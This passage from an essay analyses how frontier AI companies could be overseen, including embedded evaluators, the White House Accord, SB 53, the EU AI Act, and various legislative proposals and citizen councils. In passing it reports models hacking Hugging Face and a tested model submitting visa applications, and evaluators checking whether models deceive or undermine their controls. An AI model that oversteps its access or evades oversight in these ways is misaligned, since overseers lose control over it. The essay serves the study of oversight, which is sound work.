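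It may be hard to get an agency that is lenient with cooperative firms but strict with firms that evade. Suppose, for illustration, that being strict with either kind of firm removes 25 tons of pollution, which is worth $1 million to the public, and costs the firm $2 million. An agency that gives weight α to the firm's interests and 1 − α to the public's will hold back if 2α is greater than 1 − α, that is, if α is above one third. In this example the threshold is the same for both kinds of firm, so an agency sympathetic enough to avoid hounding a cooperative firm will also fail to punish one that evades.

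Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is a professional culture in which officials lose their colleagues' respect both for harassing firms that cooperate and for going easy on firms that cheat. An AI regulator with such a culture would forgive a late form from a company that had voluntarily delayed a risky model, but would not forgive a company for skipping a safety test. This sounds right, but legislation can't create a culture, and a new agency would have to build one while companies were already lobbying it.

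### Adding a public interest group

Ayres and Braithwaite therefore add a third player. Under tripartism, a public interest group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. At a factory, the third player could be an elected safety representative who accompanies the inspector, reads the report and can go to court if the inspector overlooks a dangerous machine.

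If the agency lets a firm cheat, the group can now act by itself, so the firm has to win over both. In Scholz's example, a firm saves $1 million a year by evading the rules if the agency tolerates it. If winning over each overseer costs $400,000 a year, capturing the agency alone is worthwhile, but capturing the agency and two groups would cost $1.2 million, more than the firm saves. Some activists would refuse any bribe. Ayres and Braithwaite ask what company would be foolish enough to offer one to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner.

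The group also helps with a more ordinary cause of capture, most officials' dislike of conflict. Leniency is the easy choice when only the firm will complain, but it is less comfortable when a well-informed group will complain too. The official can also tell the firm that the group would sue if the agency did nothing.

Tripartism draws on the theories of both non-domination and countervailing power. Ayres and Braithwaite argue explicitly for countervailing power on behalf of people whose interests are too scattered to defend easily. They also place their work in the republican tradition, and Braithwaite had already written a republican theory of criminal justice with Pettit.

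Companies may fear that a group would sue them whatever they did. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that excluding groups makes them more aggressive. A group that can't tell whether a firm is cheating can't reward it for cooperating, so it does best to demand strict enforcement every time. Leaders who have no real results to show their members also have more reason to stage fights.

The evidence is mixed. Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective in American states where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by complaints to the regulator, and poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. Joseph Rees found that workers and managers on joint safety committees at American construction sites usually agreed quickly on practical repairs, whether or not a rule required them. When they disagreed, managers sometimes simply announced what would happen. This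 suggests a group is more likely to be too weak than too aggressive.

### Who guards the group

A firm could also capture the group. Ayres and Braithwaite propose "contestable guardianship" rather than appointing another body to watch the group, since that body would need watching too. A group's leaders may stay honest if members can vote them out and other groups are ready to replace theirs, just as a monopolist may keep its prices low if a rival could easily enter the market.

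*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, published in 1993, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and concludes that their proposals would probably not make regulation serve the general welfare any better. Even a completely honest group can have interests of its own. A publishers' association might defend journalists who depend on an AI model but settle for a generous licensing deal, and a safety charity might find that alarming its donors raises more money than reaching an agreement.

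Ayres and Braithwaite accept much of this. They say the group will more often than not represent a private interest, and they would let car rental firms help enforce rules on the quality of cars. They care mainly that somebody with a reason to object can see what is going on. This answer is reasonable where several groups with different interests take part, but weaker for their simplest version, in which the state or a council of groups picks a single group, because a government could pick its friends.

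Secrecy makes AI companies harder to oversee in a way that mostly doesn't apply to factories. Guardianship is contestable only if members and rivals can find out what deals their representatives have made. But an AI company has good reasons to keep some things secret, such as how it protects a model's weights from thieves. The more its overseers have to keep confidential, the harder it is for anyone else to tell whether they are doing their job.

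### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 two leading companies began to admit outside evaluators, which is the closest thing frontier AI has to tripartism. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explained why this was needed in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had usually tested a model shortly before its release, but some of the worst dangers arise earlier, when a company uses the model internally. Testing that late could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

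Anthropic acted first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company can't veto what they publish.

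OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and listed four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

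| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Right to publish | Yes, without a company veto | Yes, though OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
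| Right to explain limits | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo Research can explain its conditions and limits |
| Who can end it | Anthropic | Pilots expire, and any extension needs OpenAI's consent |

METR's terms are better on nearly every point, but its first results show how much redaction matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers. A table lists the kinds of evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, but readers have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence shows.

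OpenAI's assessors have narrower access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the agreements and the choice of groups, but noted that Altman had pledged employee-level access in September. In early December, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that, according to Apollo Research, the company had narrowed its pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its assessment was useful here, because the public might otherwise have mistaken an inconclusive result for a reassuring one.

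### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from a company's staff, so it matters whether staff feel free to talk to them. OpenAI said on October 9, five weeks before it announced the four assessors, that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

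OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

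Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company may fairly punish staff who mishandle secrets, even if they meant well. But employees who read both accounts could reasonably conclude that talking to an evaluator is risky, and they may say less even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The kindly master's slaves hold back for the same reason. OpenAI's arrangements for its assessors include a protocol for discussions with employees, but the company enforces it, which will reassure employees less than an outside body that could review a dismissal.

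### Whether a check that the company can dismiss is a check

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it, and that METR's team is too small. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

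The social ties are a concern because Ayres and Braithwaite expect both cooperation and capture where such ties exist. But they aren't evidence that METR has gone easy on anyone, and METR did tell readers how much Anthropic had redacted. METR should also be able to survive losing any one company's goodwill, since it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

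The point about authority is harder to answer. Pettit would not say that evaluators control a company that lets them in and can send them away, any more than an inspector controls a master who invites him to the house. Lovett's view is less demanding, but it leads to the same answer because a new chief executive might end the arrangement.

Galbraith's theory gives a little more reason for optimism, because companies want a credible statement that outsiders have examined their models, and an evaluator can provide one. If Anthropic expelled METR after a critical report, METR could say so publicly. Anthropic would find the expulsion awkward to explain, especially since it has pledged under the White House Accord to work with outside evaluators. This gives METR some bargaining power, but a company that can choose among several evaluators does not need any particular one.

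Under Ayres and Braithwaite's contestable guardianship, a group that is too soft on a firm risks losing its place to a tougher rival. Letting the firm choose the group reverses this incentive, because the firm can replace a tough group with a softer one. Evaluators might resist this pressure if they all insisted on the same terms and refused to replace a colleague whom a company had expelled, much as union members refuse to cross a picket line.

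The evaluators also lack most of what tripartism would give them. They get some of the company's information, but they can't sue, stop a release, or negotiate alongside a regulator. They can inform people who do have power, such as legislators, courts and large customers, so they are valuable to an oversight system but can't replace one.

So far, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have also examined only part of what AI companies decide. They are studying how fast AI research is moving and whether models deceive people or escape control. Nobody has asked them to find out whether a company quietly changed a model that a newspaper was using to investigate that company.

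## Which institutional designs the theories recommend

Outside evaluation is one way to oversee frontier AI companies. Governments and companies have proposed or adopted several others, from a voluntary pact at the White House to a European law with large fines. Pettit's and Galbraith's theories are too general to determine which is best, but they suggest questions to ask about each.

### Eight tests

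Four tests come from Pettit's idea that a power is harmless to freedom when the people subject to it control it.

- A law defines the power. An official who can act only on listed grounds has less room to punish a critic.
- Whoever uses the power gives reasons. People who lose can then judge whether they were unlucky or whether somebody was out to get them.
- The company and the people its models affect can both challenge a decision before a body that can change it.
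- The public has equal influence over the rules, usually through elected lawmakers.

Another four come from Galbraith's account of how weak parties become strong enough to bargain.

- The overseer has money and staff that the company can't take away.
- It can find out what the company is doing.
- It has something to withhold that the company wants, as a union has its members' labour.
- No single party controls the whole arrangement.

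Galbraith didn't insist on several opposing parties, since he was content with one strong union facing one strong employer. But having several overseers answers Stigler's objection that two strong parties may simply share the gains, because a company finds it harder to reach a deal with several overseers than with one.

Pettit's tests apply to the company's power as well as the overseer's. An advisory committee with no powers could hardly dominate anyone, but a company that ignores it is as unchecked as before.

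### The White House Accord

Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, to let outsiders evaluate them, and to have an independent board committee review progress. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce these promises, though President Trump called them "morally binding".

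In December the companies agreed to deadlines. By December 31 each has to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

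The Accord could carry a risk of public domination even though it gives officials no new legal power, because the officials who supervise it have plenty of power from their other jobs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs their task force. His deputies include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, who wrote the memo that the Department of War used against Anthropic. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael will also build the system companies will use to warn the government about hacks and other incidents.

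A voluntary pact can leave officials with more discretion than a statute would. In October, after a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, the task force told companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". It proposed no rule about what counts as a delay or what the consequences would be. A company that wants military contracts or fears an investigation therefore has reason to guess what would please these officials, and it can't appeal if they are displeased.

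The Accord also does little about the companies' own power. Each company chooses and pays its auditor and can ignore a bad report. Congress never voted on the promises, and they give customers no right to sue if a company breaks one. Still, the published dates will let journalists check in January what each company has done. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was only a start.

An earlier arrangement has similar faults. Under an executive order from June, companies can give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but the agencies can't approve or block a release, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported. The government kept the terms of this review confidential. In September a coalition asked the president to publish them, in a letter on the website of the advocacy group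 ARI (2026). The request seems hard to refuse on Pettit's view, because people can't challenge a process whose terms they aren't allowed to read.

### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some similar promises into legal duties. Its main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publicly justify any significant changes. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

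The attorney general has to persuade a court, so the company can answer the case against it. Employees can sue if the company retaliates against them. Members of the public can report an incident, but only the attorney general can seek the penalties. According to Duball, the lawyers who brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack relied on a California computer-crime law.

SB 53 lets each company write its own framework. This is no longer the pure self-regulation that Lovett rejects, since a company that breaks its own rules now breaks the law. But the company can still loosen those rules if it explains why. The maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year. Large companies probably comply more to avoid embarrassment than to avoid the fine.

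The EU's AI Act has much stronger penalties. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents, run its own tests, require changes and order a model off the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $65 billion, the limit would be almost $2 billion.

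A developer can dispute the "systemic risk" label and challenge the Commission in the EU's courts. A business that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the rules. This right would help a small firm that sells a diagnostic system to hospitals, but not the hospitals' patients. They would have to go through a national authority or an ordinary court.

The AI Act comes closer to passing all eight tests than any other arrangement now in force. It does worst on equal public influence. Europeans elect the Parliament that voted for the Act, but they have little say over the officials who decide what counts as adequate testing. People outside Europe have no say, even if a developer changes its model for everyone to satisfy the Commission. SB 53 has the same defect on a smaller scale, since only Californians elect the attorney general who enforces it.

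### OpenAI's plan for testing before release

OpenAI proposed a federal law in a June 2026 blueprint. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the proposal, a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would test the most capable models before the public could use them. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The company would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

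Khan thinks that a test nobody can fail cannot block anything, and that the proposal amounts to government testing plus a duty to disclose. Khan thinks this would work for most risks but not for catastrophes, which neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo.

An agency with no power to refuse approval can't trade it for favours, which is an advantage for anyone worried about ministers misusing their power. The blueprint also gives the tests some force by barring federal agencies from using models that haven't had a recognised evaluation. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could sell its untested model to the public but not to the government, so a company that wanted federal contracts would have a reason to want CAISI well staffed.

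The blueprint does worse on legal limits. Its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which it doesn't define. Khan warns that such definitions can take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and four years later the government still hadn't settled which ones they must report. The blueprint also rejects blanket immunity from lawsuits without saying who could sue or how careful a company would have to be.

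Companies would decide what to redact from their own reports. An annual audit would check whether a company followed its framework, but not whether the redactions were justified. Khan would have companies file an unredacted version with the regulator and let someone rule on disputed redactions. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests this would be useful.

One of the blueprint's priorities is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, but there is no agreed way to measure it. CAISI would develop a measure with the companies, using data they supply. Khan argues that whoever shapes the measure largely decides what counts as dangerous, so even if Congress wrote a perfectly neutral law, the industry could determine its effect without bribing or even lobbying anyone. Khan accepts that the companies have to contribute their expertise. The remedy is to publish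 the methods, let independent experts check them and leave the final wording to the public body.

The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. Congress could do that quickly, but CAISI's methods would take years, so SB 53 could be gone for a time with nothing working in its place. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests were ready.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

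On November 30, Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists the main steps. Companies would have to assess risks and accept independent audits, with evaluators working inside the companies. Companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could block training or releases.

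Anthropic had proposed a more detailed framework in June. According to The Decoder, companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop them from seeking out a lenient evaluator. That would remove one weakness of the current arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Under this plan, the overseer could withhold more than under any other American proposal discussed here, so Congress's definition of that power would matter more. The limits suggested earlier for any blocking power, such as listed grounds and a right of appeal, would be essential. Even with those limits, the D.C. Circuit's deference in the Anthropic case suggests that an appeal might be weak if the government cited national security.

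The waiting period is easier to defend on republican grounds. It applies automatically and gives outsiders time to learn about a model and raise objections. If the rule covered only models much stronger than earlier ones, officials would have some discretion, because they would have to decide which models qualified.

David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. He had also attacked the industry's warnings in September, suggesting that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The capture charge is premature if taken literally, because the agency that would enforce the plan doesn't exist yet. But Sacks could reasonably predict that the rules would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

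If complying costs any developer $20 million a year, a company with $65 billion in revenue would spend about 0.03 percent of it, and one with $500 million would spend 4 percent. Amodei's earlier point that Anthropic favours rules that spare smaller companies answers the accusation for start-ups, but a company that has just passed $500 million and is becoming a serious competitor would still face the full cost at once. Charging companies in proportion to their revenue would deal with this better than an exemption. The waiting period probably works against Anthropic's interest, at least while it has one of the strongest models, because rivals could use the time to catch up.

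A company could also capture the agency later and use its blocking power against competitors. That is harder if the agency can block only on listed grounds and must publish its reasons, and if rivals can appeal.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. In a September essay, Amodei compared METR's access to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. He also doubts that Amodei's moral concerns can ever align with his financial interests, and points out that those concerns haven't led Amodei to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

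Sacks and Karpf both distrust rules that a company proposes for its own industry, though Karpf wants stronger regulation and Sacks wants less. Their suspicion is a good reason to read a proposal closely, but it can't show that the rules are bad. A rule that benefits Anthropic may still protect the public, and blocking powers written into law would bind Anthropic whatever its motives for requesting them.

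Congress may soon have to decide how to regulate AI. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind urged strict limits on the same day. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) predicts that they will be more willing to legislate, although the White House may resist.

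### Regulating companies instead of models

Any such law has to say whom it covers. Many proposals would cover models based on the computing power used to train them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to companies instead, based for example on how much they spend each year on AI research or computing. They expect this to cover few businesses, since only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems.

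Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI's o1 model, released the same year, improved its answers by using more computing power when answering, which such a threshold does not count. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly not have been covered.

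Training compute is also hard to count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include the computing power used when a developer restarts a failed run from an earlier point or uses one model to generate training data for another. A company could structure its training to stay just under the limit. Regulators who suspected this would have to investigate, which would burden both sides without improving safety.

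Officials can check a spending threshold against a company's accounts, so they have less to argue about. A law that uses one can also cover company practices that are not properties of any model, such as how a company guards its secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't discuss customers, but the same approach could cover a company that quietly changes a model a newspaper depends on.

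A hostile government could still set the proposed threshold to target one company, and a company that spends little may build something dangerous, especially if it starts from an open model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models and uses should keep some role. SB 53 already combines a company's revenue with a model's training compute, so it could miss a rich company that learned to train powerful models with little compute.

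Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the covered companies should have to do, so lawmakers could add their idea to SB 53 or to Amodei's plan.

### Citizen councils

None of these designs is well suited to deciding what a model should treat as right or true. If a regulator could order a company to change how its model discusses politics, the government would gain a powerful propaganda tool. If the company decides alone, the public has no say. A body of citizens, such as the constitution council that the legal scholar Kevin Frazier has proposed, might take part of the decision away from the company without giving it to the government.

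Suppose a law required each large developer to submit any change to its model's constitution for review by a council of citizens chosen by lot. The council would hear from the company and its critics, decide whether to reject the change, and publish its reasons. It could not write rules of its own, so a majority on the council couldn't make a model promote the majority's opinions. Courts could still hear complaints from people who thought an approved change violated their rights.

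Such a council would do better than any agency on equal public influence, because every adult would have the same chance of serving. But equal chances don't guarantee a representative council. A council of 24 would have about an 8 percent chance (0.9^24) of including nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of the population. With 100 members, the chance would be less than one in 30,000. A small council would therefore need quotas for different groups.

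Galbraith's tests are harder for the council to pass. Members chosen by lot have no staff and know little about how companies train models, so whoever briefs them can steer them. A company could also publish one constitution and train its model to follow another, so the council would need independent evaluators to check how the model behaves. If the council could only advise, it would lack the "participation teeth" that Maas wants. It looks useful for questions about model values, where ordinary judgement counts for a lot, but much less useful for deciding whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

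### How the designs compare

In the table, "open" means that the answer depends on how lawmakers fill in the details.

| Design | Law defines power | Reasons | Right to challenge | Equal public influence | Own resources | Information | Something to withhold | No single control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Only informally | No |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Small fines | Yes |
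| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Partly | Partly | Open | Partly | Open | Partly | Government purchases | Partly |
| Amodei's plan | Open | Open | Open | Partly | Open | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Company-based coverage | Yes | Open | Open | Open | Open | Partly | Open | Open |
| Citizen council with a veto | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Open | Open | Yes | Partly |

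Adding up the answers would be misleading, because one failure can cancel several successes. For example, an overseer that has excellent information but can't withhold anything the company needs can only complain, and an overseer that can block any model for any reason may be worse than no overseer.

These designs are meant mostly to prevent disasters, and few of them protect people who depend on a company. Khan notes that OpenAI's idea of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and harm to consumers. The AI Act would entitle a newspaper that built its own search tool on a model to some technical information about the model, but not to a year's notice before the developer withdrew it. A law on notice and appeals would do more to address the republican complaint about private power than any of these designs, and it would need few experts.

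### One strong agency or several bodies

Galbraith's theory seems to support having one strong agency. A union that split into rival branches would bargain badly, and similarly, several small regulators might each be too weak to counter a frontier company's power. Suppose a country has 60 suitable experts and a thorough test of a frontier model takes a team of 40. A single agency could run the test, but if the experts were split evenly among three agencies, none would have enough people to do it.

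Republicans have traditionally wanted to divide power so that a faction can't gain all of it by seizing a single agency. But when more bodies can block a release, more useful models are wrongly held back. In the earlier illustration, a company and a regulator each had a 0.2 chance of misjudging a model. If a second independent regulator with the same error rate could also block releases, all three would have to err before a harmful model got out, so the probability of that would fall to 0.2³, or 0.008. The probability that at least one of them would wrongly block a useful model would rise to 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488, so nearly half of all useful models would never reach the public.

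Lawmakers can resolve most of this conflict by separating expertise from the power to act on it. A single public testing body could employ the scarce experts and publish its findings, but have no power to block anything. Several other bodies could then act on those findings. A safety agency could block a model on a few listed grounds, state attorneys general could sue, a tribunal could hear complaints from dependent customers, and government buyers could refuse to purchase. An official who wanted to punish a company would need the testers' evidence, and the testers could not grant companies favours because they would have no enforcement power.

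All these bodies would still rely on the same tests, so a company that influenced the tests would influence every one of the bodies. Outside evaluators would need enough access to repeat the important tests. Bagg's paid contrarians and Ayres and Braithwaite's public interest groups would also be useful here.

The theories also disagree about government contracts. Galbraith would welcome a state that used its buying power to refuse untested models. Pettit would worry about an official who could decide which tests count after seeing who had applied. A published testing standard that applies to every supplier would remove most of that official's discretion while letting the state keep most of its bargaining power.

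### When the regulator is short of experts

All of these designs need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies. Khan says a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Running tests costs comparatively little, so the main difficulty is competing with the companies' salaries. Many recruits would come from the companies and might expect to return, so Khan recommends waiting periods between jobs and rules that keep officials out of cases involving former employers.

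A shortage of testing staff affects the designs differently. Suppose five companies each release four models a year and an agency can properly test only twelve of the twenty. Under OpenAI's deadline rule, the other eight would reach the public untested. Under a law that required approval for every release, the eight would wait, and after a year the queue would amount to eight months of work. Officials would have to decide whose model to test first, and they might leave a company that had annoyed them until last. Understaffing would give officials back the arbitrary power that a careful statute had removed.

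Khan suggests giving an agency that misses its deadline a limited extension instead of letting the model through automatically. That would help during a busy month, but not if the agency could never keep up. If the law set a fee for each test and every developer paid it into a public fund, the agency's budget would grow with its workload. The law could also require the agency to test models in the order developers applied, except in an emergency.

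SB 53 needs fewer staff because the companies do most of the work, but an attorney general without experts can tell whether a company followed its framework, not whether the framework was good. The AI Office can demand documents but doesn't have the staff time to read them. The Accord depends on auditors, and Khan doubts that enough qualified ones exist. Six companies trying to hire auditors by the same date in December would mostly be competing for the same people. Since there are only about five frontier developers, Khan thinks government staff could do the assessments, perhaps sooner than a new auditing industry could, and without depending on the companies for fees.

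Another possibility, mentioned in OpenAI's blueprint, is to have AI do some of the assessing. This could let a small staff cover far more models. But the agency could not safely rely on OpenAI's model to assess OpenAI.
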